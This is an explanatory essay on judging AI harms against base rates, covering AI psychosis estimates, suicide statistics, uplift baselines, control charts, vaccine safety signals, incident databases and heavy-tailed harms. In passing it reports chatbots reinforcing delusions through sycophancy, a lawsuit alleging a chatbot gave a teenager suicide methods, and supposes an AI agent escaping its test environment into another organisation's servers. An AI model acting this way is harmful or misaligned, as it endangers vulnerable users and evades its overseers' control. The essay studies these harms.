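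The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to estimate how common AI psychosis is by surveying his blog's readers, and reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He asked 4,156 people whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of it. Assuming about 150 people in each reader's circle, the survey covered 623,400 people. Readers reported 77 cases among them, or about 1 in 8,000. Alexander rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year because chatbots had been popular for only about a year.

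Alexander tested how well people can recall the condition of 150 acquaintances by asking his readers about facts he could check. Their answers implied that 0.3% of people have an identical twin and 1.2% are called Michael, against true figures of 0.4% and 1.3%. This is a good check on whether readers can count their friends, but a weaker one on whether they can diagnose them.

Readers described 66 of the cases clearly enough to classify, and 6 of those didn't seem psychotic at all. Alexander divided the other 60 by what the person was like before and after:

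| Before the chatbot | After | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | Psychotic | 19 |
| Other risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | Signs of AI psychosis | 19 |
| No known risk factors | Odd beliefs, but otherwise mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factors | Fully psychotic | 6 |

The last row is a tenth of the total, so his strict estimate is 1 in 100,000 a year. He offers both figures only as orders of magnitude.

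At a base rate of 27 per 100,000 a year, about 168 of the 623,400 people in Alexander's sample would develop a psychotic disorder in a year anyway. If even one in ten of them were using a chatbot heavily at the time, that would give 17 people whose friends might blame the chatbot, nearly three times the 6 that Alexander found. The survey is therefore compatible with chatbots causing no new psychosis, but also with chatbots having caused all six cases. That would be a rate of about 1 in 100,000, or 12,000 people a year among 1.2 billion users.

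### What a high base rate can hide

Those 12,000 people would be very hard to detect, because they would raise the rate of new psychosis among users from 27 to 28 per 100,000, well inside the meta-analysis's range of 22 to 32. Likewise, if chatbots raised their users' suicide rate by 1%, yearly suicides among 1.2 billion users would rise from 108,000 to 109,080. Those 1,080 extra deaths are more than 20 times the number of casualties in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but they would not meet that definition because they would not come from a single incident. The more common a harm already is, the more extra cases can go undetected.

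Excess harm is also a net figure, so a chatbot that prevents 3,000 suicides and causes 3,000 others has an excess of zero. An official might reasonably use the net figure to decide whether to ban the chatbot. But when deciding whether the company must fix it, the official should consider the 3,000 deaths it caused, because better safeguards could prevent them without losing the benefit.

Base rates are even less informative about an individual death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents allege in their lawsuit that the chatbot gave him information about methods and offered to help him write a suicide note. Tuquero reports that OpenAI denies responsibility and says that he showed risk factors long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.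 The expected count of 72,000 deaths among users doesn't help to settle this dispute because it contains no information about what the chatbot wrote to any of them.

Epidemiologists can get from populations to individuals with the *attributable fraction*, which is the excess count divided by the observed count. If 100 deaths are expected and 110 occur, the fraction is 10/110, or about 9%. Someone who knew nothing else about a death in that group might give a 9% chance that the product caused it. But a court has the transcripts, the medical history and the timing, and any of these can make the probability much higher or lower.

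Harm often has no single cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors thought the chatbot was one of several factors that influenced the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and decline, but not the primary cause. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* takes the same view of the wider problem, and quotes a psychiatrist, Sakata, who wants doctors to ask about AI use as they ask about alcohol or sleep. Drinking and lack of sleep can worsen a psychosis that began for other reasons. A count of new cases would miss this kind of harm, because the people affected were already ill.

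### The clinical evidence so far

Two research groups have searched the records of large numbers of patients. In the earlier study, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus University in Denmark, and his colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness (Fortune, 2026). Østergaard had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions. The search covered words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", along with common misspellings, and found 181 notes on 126 patients (PsyPost). In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders (Aarhus University, *New research*).

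Thirty-eight of 54,000 patients is 0.07%. The true number could easily be higher, since doctors can only record what patients mention. But psychiatric patients often get worse for other reasons, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many of the 38 would have got worse anyway. Østergaard himself claimed that the results support his hypothesis.

The OECD's incident monitor then logged the study itself as an AI incident. The AI-generated entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), justifies the label by stating that chatbot use had "directly led" to worse mental health and even suicides. Most definitions of an incident require causation, and the entry claims it even though the study could not show it. Anyone who later counts the monitor's entries will count this one as confirmed harm.

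In the larger study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, read the notes by hand and found 28 whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse, or 0.013% of all 215,712 patients. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary things like finding recipes.

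This difference is the closest either study comes to a controlled finding, and it suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable. It may also partly reflect how doctors take notes, since a psychiatrist meeting a patient for the first time has more reason to record what set off the episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 of the 28 cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. Three in 28 is close to Alexander's 6 in 60, although both numbers are small and depend on somebody's reading of a second-hand description.

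It is hard to see how Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, as they say it does. Theirs is the share of patients whose doctors noticed a problem with a chatbot over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users whose messages its software flagged in one week, whatever the cause. They also note that 24 of their 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, though they accept that their design cannot establish causation. Exposure explains at least part of that pattern, because the 23 months after the release made up 57% of the study period and many more people were using chatbots by the end. At a constant monthly rate, 16 of the 28 cases would have fallen in those months. GPT-4o may well have been worse than its predecessors, but showing that would require the number of cases per user.

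*The Parallel Consultation*, an August 2026 literature review, concluded that the evidence can suggest mechanisms, such as sycophantic replies that reinforce a delusion, but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

Controlled comparisons do exist for what chatbots write. Clinicians who compared replies for OpenAI in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers from its updated GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. But better replies don't necessarily prevent deaths. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues point out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least.

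### A study that could separate the two

Morrin and colleagues propose that doctors report suspected cases as they see them, that patients donate their chat transcripts, and that researchers link both to health records of admissions, medication changes and self-harm. They write that this would move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". To measure harm above the base rate, such a project would also need to include people with no suspected problem, and to record how ill each person was before using chatbots and how much they used them afterwards.

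Even in a careful study of this kind, it would be hard to tell whether heavy chatbot use led to the illness or resulted from it. Someone becoming manic sleeps very little and may spend the nights talking to a chatbot, so heavy use can be an early symptom as well as a cause. Surveys that measure use and symptoms at the same time, such as *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, can show that the two are correlated but not which came first.

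An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could not ethically assign vulnerable people to a chatbot expected to harm them, but they could compare versions that everyone considers safe. Morrin and colleagues suggest supervised experiments that compare levels of sycophancy or different ways of ending a worrying conversation. Developers could go further by giving a safer model to randomly chosen users a few months before the rest and, with users' consent to link their records, comparing the two groups' hospital admissions.

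To reliably distinguish a 10% rise in new cases of psychosis from chance variation, researchers would have to follow about 6 million people in each group for a year. Only a developer has that many users, and it would have to get their diagnoses from health services. A smaller study could follow people already in psychiatric care, whose relapse rates are far higher, but it would provide little evidence on whether chatbots make healthy people ill.

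### Attributable harm and marginal harm

So far we have compared a world with chatbots to one without them. That comparison measures *attributable harm*, which is the harm that would not have happened without AI. Laws and company frameworks often need to measure *marginal harm*, which is the extra harm from one particular model beyond what people could already do with other tools, including older models.

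Suppose a country would have 1,000 successful email frauds a year without AI. Chatbots raise the number to 1,200, and a new model raises it to 1,230. The harm attributable to AI is 230 frauds, and the new model's marginal harm is 30. Suppose also that criminals used a chatbot in 700 of the 1,230 frauds, in most cases only to fix spelling in an email that would have worked anyway. An incident database that records every case involving AI would list 700 frauds.

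California's SB 53 covers risks to which a model would "materially contribute". A contribution can be material without being decisive, so on a natural reading the phrase covers more than the 230 frauds that needed AI, though it should exclude those where a chatbot only fixed the spelling. Anthropic's 2023 policy required that the devastation would not have occurred without the model, which is closer to counting only the 230. Masley's point about Google and YouTube also depends on what would have happened anyway. If a vulnerable person would have found the same encouragement elsewhere, removing the chatbot would not have helped.

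Company frameworks usually express marginal harm as *uplift*, the improvement a model gives someone over the tools they already have. A developer can measure it by giving the same difficult task to two groups of novices, one with ordinary internet access and one that also has the model. If 10% of the first group and 25% of the second succeed, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The first group's success rate is the base rate, and it serves the same purpose as an expected count.

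### When the baseline contains AI

Ordinary internet access is a problematic baseline because it now includes AI. Search engines answer questions with language models, and free models are easy to access. Suppose that novices succeed at some dangerous task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, and that each of five successive models adds 6 percentage points. A developer that compares each model with the previous one will find an uplift of 6 points every time. If its threshold is 10 points, no model crosses it, even though the success rate rises from 10% to 40%.

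Fixing the baseline at a particular year is meant to prevent this. For biological threats, OpenAI chose 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. With a fixed baseline, the second model in the example would show an uplift of 12 points and cross the threshold. SB 53 addresses the same problem without a date, through its exclusion for information available outside foundation models. A developer can't claim the exclusion because a rival's chatbot gives the same information, but it can if a public web page does. If a chatbot wrote that page, AI output has still entered the baseline.

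A fixed baseline year also has drawbacks. Developers can't recruit new novices who have only the internet of 2021, so they must block AI tools and estimate the effect of other changes, which gets harder every year. And once every model on the market is far above the 2021 baseline, the threshold no longer distinguishes a dangerous new release from an ordinary one. If a freely downloadable model already gives novices a 40% success rate, withholding another that gives 41% protects hardly anyone. Developers need the moving baseline to decide whether to release a model, while governments need the fixed one to judge how much more dangerous the world has become. Publishing both would take little extra work once the tests have been run.

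Base rates of observed harm drift in the same way. Suppose 70% of a country's people use chatbots, and chatbots raise their users' suicide rate by 2%, from 100 deaths to 102 for a group of a given size. The national rate averages users and non-users, so it rises to 101.4. An analyst who compares users with the national rate will find an excess of only 0.6%, less than a third of the real effect. That excess will shrink as more people take up chatbots.

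Using a suicide rate from 2021 as the baseline excludes the effect of AI, but the comparison then includes everything else that has changed since, such as the end of the pandemic and the state of the economy. If those other changes would have reduced suicides among users by 3%, and chatbots raised them by 2%, then for every 100 deaths in 2021 there would now be 97 × 1.02, or about 99. Chatbots would appear to be preventing suicides when they were causing them.

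## Routine variation: telling a real change from chance

An expected count is only an average. A country that expects 100 drownings a year will almost never have exactly 100, and a year with 112 would not show that its beaches had become more dangerous. To judge whether an observed count reflects a real change, we need to know how far from the average it is likely to fall by chance alone.

Walter Shewhart worked on this problem at Bell Labs in the 1920s and divided the variation in a process by its cause. Engineers now use the term *common causes* for the many small influences that are always present, such as slight differences in raw materials or factory temperature. Together they produce routine variation, the rises, falls and clusters that occur when nothing underlying has changed. A *special cause* is something new, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of metal.

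An engineer can find and replace a worn tool, but a bad week produced by common causes has no particular explanation, and acting as if it had one can do damage. Suppose a machine cuts rods with small random errors in length, and the operator adjusts it after every rod to correct for the last error. Each rod's length then reflects two random errors, its own and the previous rod's, so the spread of lengths grows by about 40%. An AI company that rewrote its safeguards after every chance cluster of complaints could make the same mistake.

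Shewhart used the *control chart* to tell a real change from routine variation. It plots a measurement over time, with a centre line at the average and a limit on either side, usually three standard deviations away (the standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from their average). Investigators look for a special cause when a point falls outside the limits or the points form an unusual pattern, and otherwise don't try to explain individual points. A process that stays inside the limits may still be unacceptable, for example if it causes a steady four deaths a month. Lowering that average would mean redesigning the system.

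### Nine incidents in one month

For counts of incidents, the usual model of chance is the *Poisson distribution*. It applies to events that happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly *k* events is

P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

and the standard deviation is the square root of λ.

Suppose a regulator gets an average of 4 reports a month of one kind of AI incident. The standard deviation is 2, and about 80% of months will have between 2 and 6 reports. The chance of 9 or more is about 2%. An official who saw 9 reports might reasonably think something had changed.

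But the official checks every month, and the chance of at least one such month in a year is 1 − 0.9786^12, or about 23%, even if the underlying rate stays the same. If the regulator watches ten separate categories of incident, each averaging 4 reports a month, it makes 120 comparisons a year. It should then expect two or three false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one is about 93%.

Raising the limit reduces false alarms, but the regulator will then take longer to notice a real change. The table shows, for each of three limits, the chance of noticing that the true rate in one category has doubled from 4 to 8.

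| Alarm at | False alarm in a given month | In a year, one category | In a year, ten categories | Chance of catching a doubled rate each month | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 2.1% | 23% | 93% | 41% | 2.5 months |
| 11 or more | 0.3% | 3% | 29% | 18% | 5.4 months |
| 13 or more | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 6% | 16 months |

The middle row corresponds to Shewhart's limit of three standard deviations above the mean, which here is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, so any count above 10 is outside the limit. The choice of row depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with misses.

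Looking for patterns inside the limits can also help detect a real change. A 1956 handbook for factory engineers treats eight points in a row on the same side of the centre line as a warning. At an average of 4 reports a month, the chance that eight given months will all be above 4 is about 1 in 2,800. If the average doubles, that chance rises to 43%. The rule is slow, but it can detect a lasting change even if no single month falls outside the limits.

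All these figures assume that incidents are independent, and AI incidents often aren't. One flaw in a popular model can produce dozens of complaints at once. Suppose the same average of 4 reports a month comes from an average of 2 faults, each causing two reports. The chance of 9 or more reports in a month rises from 2% to 5%, and the chance of at least one such month in a year rises from 23% to 48%. Limits for an incident database should therefore be wider than the Poisson ones, and past variation in the counts is the best guide to how much wider.

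The number of comparisons can also be larger than anyone realises. A journalist who notices five similar cases in one city in one fortnight has implicitly searched every city, every fortnight and every kind of case. The Poisson probability of five such cases in that city and fortnight would be tiny, but almost irrelevant to whether the cluster arose by chance.

### Observed against expected cases after vaccination

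Vaccine regulators face this problem whenever a campaign reaches millions of people, because some of them will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence. In the autumn of 1976, the United States vaccinated 45 million people in 10 weeks against a strain of swine flu that officials feared would cause a pandemic. Sencer and Millar (2006), who worked on the programme, recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that three elderly people died after getting the vaccine at the same clinic. Investigators found no evidence that the vaccine had killed them, but the press coverage was frenzied.

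Such a cluster could arise by chance when many clinics are checked. If 10,000 clinics would each average 0.05 deaths among their patients in the days after vaccination, the chance of three or more deaths at any particular clinic is about 1 in 50,000. The chance that at least one of the clinics will have that many is about 18%.

Then doctors began to report cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome among the vaccinated. This nerve disorder causes weakness and sometimes paralysis, and it affects about 2 people in 100,000 each year, according to *Is an Increased Risk of Developing Guillain–Barré Syndrome Associated with Seasonal Influenza Vaccination?*. Four states investigated in detail and reported their data to the CDC, which calculated the rates. Its *Guillain-Barre Syndrome* (1976) gives 22 cases among vaccinated people in those states, a rate of 1.69 per million person-weeks, and 17 among the unvaccinated,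 a rate of 0.23. At the unvaccinated rate, we would expect about 3 cases among the vaccinated.

Results varied widely among the four states. The rate among vaccinated people was 1.3 times the rate among unvaccinated people in Colorado and 36 times in Alabama. But Colorado had only two vaccinated cases and Alabama only one unvaccinated case, so most of that difference could be due to chance. The ratio for the four states combined was 7.35. The government suspended the programme on 16 December based on these preliminary figures.

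Epidemiologists argued at the time over whether the excess was real or whether doctors were looking harder for the syndrome in vaccinated patients. There was some reason for the worry, because the unvaccinated rate works out at 1.2 cases per 100,000 people a year, well under the usual 2. Doctors could have been overlooking unvaccinated cases, or unvaccinated people could have been younger. But even at the usual rate, the expected count among the vaccinated would still be only about 5, and 22 cases would almost never occur by chance.

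*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) describes a nationwide search that settled most of the doubt. The search identified 1,098 patients who fell ill between October 1976 and January 1977, of whom 532 had recently had the vaccine and 543 had not. Only about a fifth of Americans had received the vaccine, so these near-equal numbers meant a higher rate among the vaccinated. The rate was higher in every adult age group, and most of the extra risk came in the first five weeks after vaccination. The researchers put the excess at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or somewhat fewer than 450 among 45 million people.

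The AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine raised a harder question in 2021, because the first comparison of observed and expected cases showed no overall increase in blood clots. Austria had suspended one batch on 7 March after reports of clots, and the comparison came the next day, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events* (2021). Clots are common, and Britain's regulator expected several hundred by chance soon after the first 24 million doses of the two vaccines then in use there.

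Over the following week, doctors in Norway and Germany noticed that several young patients had both clots in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. This combination is unusual because a shortage of platelets normally causes bleeding. The agency shifted its attention from clots in general to this rare kind.

On 18 March the agency's safety committee published its findings, which Belgium's medicines regulator, AFMPS, summarised. About 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine. The committee had 469 reports of clots of all kinds, fewer than expected in the general population. But among people under 50, there had been 12 cases of clots in the brain's veins within 14 days of vaccination, when the committee would have expected 1.35.

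### Why the rare clot stood out

If the true average is 1.35 cases, the chance of 12 or more is about 1 in 45 million. Ten extra cases of a common illness with 500 expected would not have stood out, because chance alone would produce 510 or more about a third of the time. The standard deviation is about 22, so the excess would have to reach 67 cases to lie three standard deviations above the average. Chance variation grows with the square root of the expected count, so the same excess is harder to detect when more cases are expected.

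Errors in the base rate widen this difference. If the estimate for the common illness is 5% too low, there will seem to be 25 extra cases. Even a much larger error would matter less for the rare illness. Tripling its base rate would raise the expected count to about 4, and the chance of 12 or more cases would still be only about 1 in 1,000.

A large enough error in the base rate could still change the conclusion, however. According to the EMA report, the usual estimates for clots in the brain's veins were 2 to 5 cases per million people a year, but two recent studies had found 13.2 and 15.7. If the expected count of 1.35 had been based on the lowest of these rates and the highest was correct, the true expected count would have been nearly 11, and 12 cases would have been unremarkable.

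The patients' low platelets were stronger evidence than the number of clots. The agency reviewed the records of 18 patients with these clots, and 12 had low platelets. *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia* covers Finland's national records, in which 18 of 117 confirmed cases, or about 15%, had low platelets. At that rate, about 3 of the agency's 18 patients would have had them. This comparison doesn't depend on how many people had the vaccine or how common the clots are, but it could mislead if doctors were more likely to report the strangest cases.

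In the Finnish records, the combination normally occurred in 0.18 people per million in any 28 days. The expected count among the 200,397 people who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine was therefore about 0.04, but there were two cases. At the normal rate, the chance of two or more was about 1 in 1,600, so these two cases provided stronger evidence than hundreds of ordinary clots could have. A later study of three Nordic countries, *Analysis of Thromboembolic and Thrombocytopenic Events*, also linked the vaccine to clots in the brain's veins and to low platelets.

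The early reassurance about ordinary clots was weaker than it looked. Doctors have little reason to report an ordinary clot in a 70-year-old, so a count of voluntary reports can fall below the expected number even when the true count is above it. According to the review *COVID-19 Pathogenesis*, Pottegård and colleagues used health records on about 281,000 vaccinated Danes and Norwegians and found 59 clots in the veins, where 30 were expected. That excess might partly reflect who was vaccinated first. A British study, *Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after vaccination against and infection with SARS-CoV-2*, found more clots than expected after the Pfizer vaccine as well.

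AI harms include both kinds. Suicide among chatbot users resembles the ordinary clots because the expected count is very large. An AI agent that leaves its test environment and enters another organisation's servers resembles the rare clots. Without AI the expected count would be zero, so a single confirmed case shows that AI has created a new kind of event. Statistics are needed only to estimate how often it happens.

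### How often the vaccine method gives false alarms

In *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2021) tested how reliable these comparisons are, using four American databases of medical records and several vaccines, including those for flu, shingles and HPV. They chose 93 health problems that no vaccine could plausibly cause and counted how many the standard method flagged as side effects. They also added simulated cases to the records, raising the rate of some conditions to 1.5, 2 or 4 times the true rate, and counted how many of these known effects the method missed.

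The method missed at most 20% of the simulated effects but wrongly flagged between 20% and 100% of the harmless conditions. Adjusting for age and sex helped somewhat, but in 12 of 13 analyses at least 40% of the harmless conditions still looked like side effects. Chance can't explain this, because a conventional test should wrongly flag only 5% of harmless conditions. The vaccinated people differed from the comparison group in ways that the base rates didn't capture, so more data would have made the analysts more confident in the wrong answer.

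Li and colleagues used the harmless conditions to measure the bias and then corrected for it. This brought false alarms down to the intended level, but the method then missed more real effects. Researchers could try the same with chatbots. If heavy users also had 15% more broken ankles and appendicitis than the base rate predicts, a 15% excess of psychosis would be weak evidence that the chatbot had harmed them.

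The experiment also showed that the method detects problems faster when people take up a product more quickly. For flu vaccines, which most recipients get within a few weeks, it could detect problems within one or two months. For vaccines with slower uptake, it took up to nine months. A chatbot update that reaches a billion people overnight is closer to the flu vaccine, so developers could in principle detect problems quickly if they linked usage to health records.

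### What AI incident counts measure

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This 55% rise is far too big to be Poisson variation, since the difference of 129 is more than five standard deviations. Something changed. The number alone can't show whether AI became more dangerous, because it depends on several things at once:

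incidents recorded = use of AI × harmful events per use × share that somebody reports × share that editors enter

Suppose use grows by 20%, the share of events that reach the press by 15%, and the share of those that editors record by 12%. The incident count is multiplied by 1.20 × 1.15 × 1.12 ≈ 1.55, a rise of about 55%, even though the danger per use stays the same.

All of these factors have probably grown. TIME reported that the rise partly reflected more media attention, since the database collects news stories that members of the public and experts send in. The OECD notes on its incident monitor that incidents "seem to be getting more media attention lately" but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is a crude correction for coverage, because more stories about AI stocks would lower it even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

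The count also depends on how editors collect incidents. Atherton (2026), who edits the AI Incident Database, reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that it added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026. Judging by the incident numbers, it added 109 more in the following three months and 148 between May and July. Atherton says some of this last batch came from working through old reporting and from systematic collecting, which can produce "very pronounced clusters". One cluster came from Kosovo, and the batch also included a number of incidents involving autonomous vehicles.

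By 19 September, entry numbers on the AI Incident Database front page had reached 1697. Two of the five newest entries described a police lieutenant's arrest in Kansas in 2022 and a knife attack in Zürich in 2024. Anyone using entry numbers to count 2026 incidents would include both. Sorting by event date avoids that error, but recent months will always show too few incidents until later reports are added. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the figures for past years keep changing.

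In the Kansas case, the lieutenant used a licence-plate reading system to track his estranged wife, and the newest entry describes another officer who did much the same in California. One editor might class these cases as AI incidents, while another might see an old form of police misconduct carried out with newer technology. If editors become more willing to include such cases, the count will rise even if the misconduct is no more common.

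Different definitions and methods give very different totals. The OECD's monitor, which collects news automatically, recorded 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. That is more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. By early December the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards.

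Serious harm is harder to overlook, but severity ratings also vary. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the software behind MIT's tracker, and spot-checks at the time suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity score one or two points away from a human's. The developers have since improved the software, and MIT now says it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The tracker has also gone from 10 types of harm to 13, adding psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation. As a result, a case of chatbot-induced delusion that would have rated "Negligible" on all ten original scales could now receive a high score.

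Counts can also hide a real increase. Companies rarely publicise failures inside their laboratories, and journalists lose interest in a harm once it becomes familiar. If editors had time for only about 110 entries every three months, the count would stay level even if incidents increased.

The databases are still valuable for learning what kinds of thing go wrong, since one well-documented case can be enough to show that. A better way to measure trends would be to fix a definition and a list of sources, search those sources the same way each year, and divide the count by some measure of use. Even a rough correction for use can change the apparent trend. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by 50% between October 2025 and September 2026, while three-monthly additions to the AI Incident Database grew by 37% between the winter and the summer. Additions per user may have fallen, although ChatGPT is only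 one of many AI products.

### Why a record may mean nothing

Control charts work best when no single event can dominate the total. Many kinds of harm are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very large events account for much of the total. The simplest model of this is a *power law*, in which the share of events larger than *x* is

(*m* / *x*)^*a*

where *m* is the size of the smallest event counted and *a* is the *tail exponent*. A smaller exponent means that large events are more common.

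Suppose there are 1,000 incidents a year, and their sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5. The share that exceed 50 times the minimum size is 50^(−1.5), or about 0.0028, which is about 3 incidents a year. If size means casualties and the minimum is one, these incidents would pass California's threshold of 50. The largest 1% of incidents would account for about 22% of all the harm.

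The expected number of large incidents depends heavily on the exponent, which can't be estimated precisely from small samples. With an exponent of 1.2 instead of 1.5, about 9 incidents a year would exceed 50 times the minimum. With an exponent of 2, there would be one every two or three years.

More incidents also mean larger ones, as the table shows for an exponent of 1.5.

| Incidents a year | Expected number above 50 times the minimum | Typical (median) size of the year's largest |
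|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 128 times the minimum |
| 2,000 | 6 | 203 times the minimum |
| 10,000 | 28 | 593 times the minimum |

If AI use grows tenfold, the worst incident of the year will typically be more than four times as bad as before, even if individual incidents are no more dangerous. Headlines about "the worst AI incident yet" are therefore weak evidence that AI systems have become more harmful. The larger harm is still real, and hospitals and insurers have to prepare for it whatever the reason.

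The chance of a new record doesn't depend on the exponent. If all incidents come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest so far. After nine years with 1,000 incidents each, a tenth year with 1,000 has a 10% chance of setting the record. If the tenth year has 3,000 incidents instead, its chance is 25%, because it accounts for a quarter of the 12,000 to date.

Setting limits at three standard deviations on monthly harm totals would fail here. With a tail exponent of 2 or less, the theoretical standard deviation is infinite, and the figure calculated from past data jumps whenever a very large event occurs. Counting the events above some fixed size works better. If the expected number of incidents above 50 times the minimum is 2.8 a year, 7 or more would have about a 1 in 40 chance of occurring and would be worth investigating. If the number of incidents of all sizes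 had doubled that year, 7 would be unremarkable, since chance would produce at least that many a third of the time.

### Wars, terrorist attacks and quiet periods

Wars are a well-studied case of heavy-tailed harm. Half of the wars between states since 1823 killed fewer than about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, some 2,100 times as many, according to the figures in Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. (Battle deaths exclude most civilian deaths.)

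The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the mid-twentieth century that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that wars break out at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and could not reject either. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the tail exponent was about 0.53, far lower than in the example above. (Clauset gives it as 1.53, following a convention that adds one.) With an exponent of 0.53, doubling the size threshold reduces the expected number of wars above it by only about 30%, compared with 65% for an exponent of 1.5.

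Many historians and political scientists believe that the world became more peaceful after 1945. Clauset defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which covers the deadliest quarter of the wars on his list. There were 19 large wars between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only 5 between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years, which looks like a clear improvement.

Clauset tested whether chance could explain it by simulating many alternative histories. He kept the real dates on which wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the real list, so the underlying danger never changed. In 62% of these histories, at least 64 years passed with 5 or fewer large wars. In 11%, there was a period comparable in violence to 1914 to 1939, which had 10 large wars.

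The 62% is high partly because a quiet stretch could have begun at many points in the 181 years. At the average rate for all 181 years, a 64-year period chosen in advance would have about 8.5 large wars, and a simple Poisson calculation gives a 15% chance of 5 or fewer. But people singled out the post-war period afterwards, because it was quiet.

Clauset then calculated how long the peace would have to last to count as evidence of a real change. If large wars continued at the slower post-war rate, the pattern would take about 100 years from 2003 to become statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If there were no large wars at all, it would become significant only a few decades sooner. Nuclear deterrence or trade may well have made large wars less likely, but the result suggests that any change was too modest to show up in so short a record.

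The choice of exposure is also open to dispute. Clauset counted wars and deaths in absolute numbers. Others divide by the world's population, which has grown so much that almost any series of wars then appears to decline. Clauset objects that dividing this way assumes a larger population in one country makes a war in a distant one bloodier. For AI, dividing by the number of users makes sense for harms that each user risks separately, such as bad medical advice. It makes little sense for a model escaping during testing, because that risk depends more on the number of tests than on the number of users.

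If a disaster occurs on average once every *T* years, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*t*/*T*), which falls below the usual 5% threshold only when *t* is at least about three times *T*. Clauset's model gives one war as large as the Second World War every 161 years on average. Even if that rate has not changed, there was about a 60% chance of no such war in the 81 years since 1945. The gap would have to last about 480 years for that chance to fall below 5%.

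The same statistics apply to shocks such as large terrorist attacks. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest attack. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), Clauset and Woodard fitted several heavy-tailed models to a worldwide database of attacks and estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack of that size since 1968. With those odds, bad luck can explain the attacks without a new kind of terrorism, though many analysts treated them as an outlier that no model could cover.

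In a published *Discussion* of the paper (2013), White doubted that such a probability was very useful and questioned predicting rare human acts from history alone. Clauset and Woodard replied in their *Rejoinder* (2014) that attack sizes follow a remarkably regular pattern, which suggests that the frequency of smaller attacks can be used to estimate the chance of large ones. Their wide range partly supports White, because a planner would prepare differently for an 11% chance than for a 35% chance. But treating the largest event as an outlier amounts to giving it a probability of almost zero, which is a worse estimate than either figure.

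The reasoning works only if small and large events come from the same process. That is plausible for wars, since Clauset, Walter and colleagues found that large wars mostly become large by escalating. In yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008, fighting was about as likely to become 10 or even 100 times deadlier from one year to the next as to become less deadly by the same factor. How long a war lasted explained little of its size. The civil war between Ethiopia's government and the Oromo Liberation Front had caused about 650 deaths in 25 years, while China's civil war killed more than a million people in four years. A war's first year is therefore a poor guide to its final death toll. If some AI incidents escalate in the same way, a severity rating from the first week will not reliably predict how much harm they eventually cause.

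The frequency of minor AI incidents may be a poor guide to the chance of severe ones, because the two can have little in common. For example, the number of wrong answers from chatbots is of almost no use in estimating the chance of a pandemic started with an AI model's help. AI's history is also too short to provide much evidence. If disasters with more than 50 casualties occurred on average once every ten years at a constant level of use, ruling out that rate at the 5% level would take 30 years without one. If use doubles every year, about half of all exposure to date falls in the latest year, so most of the earlier years without a disaster add very little evidence.

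## Automated driving: AI harm measured against a known human rate

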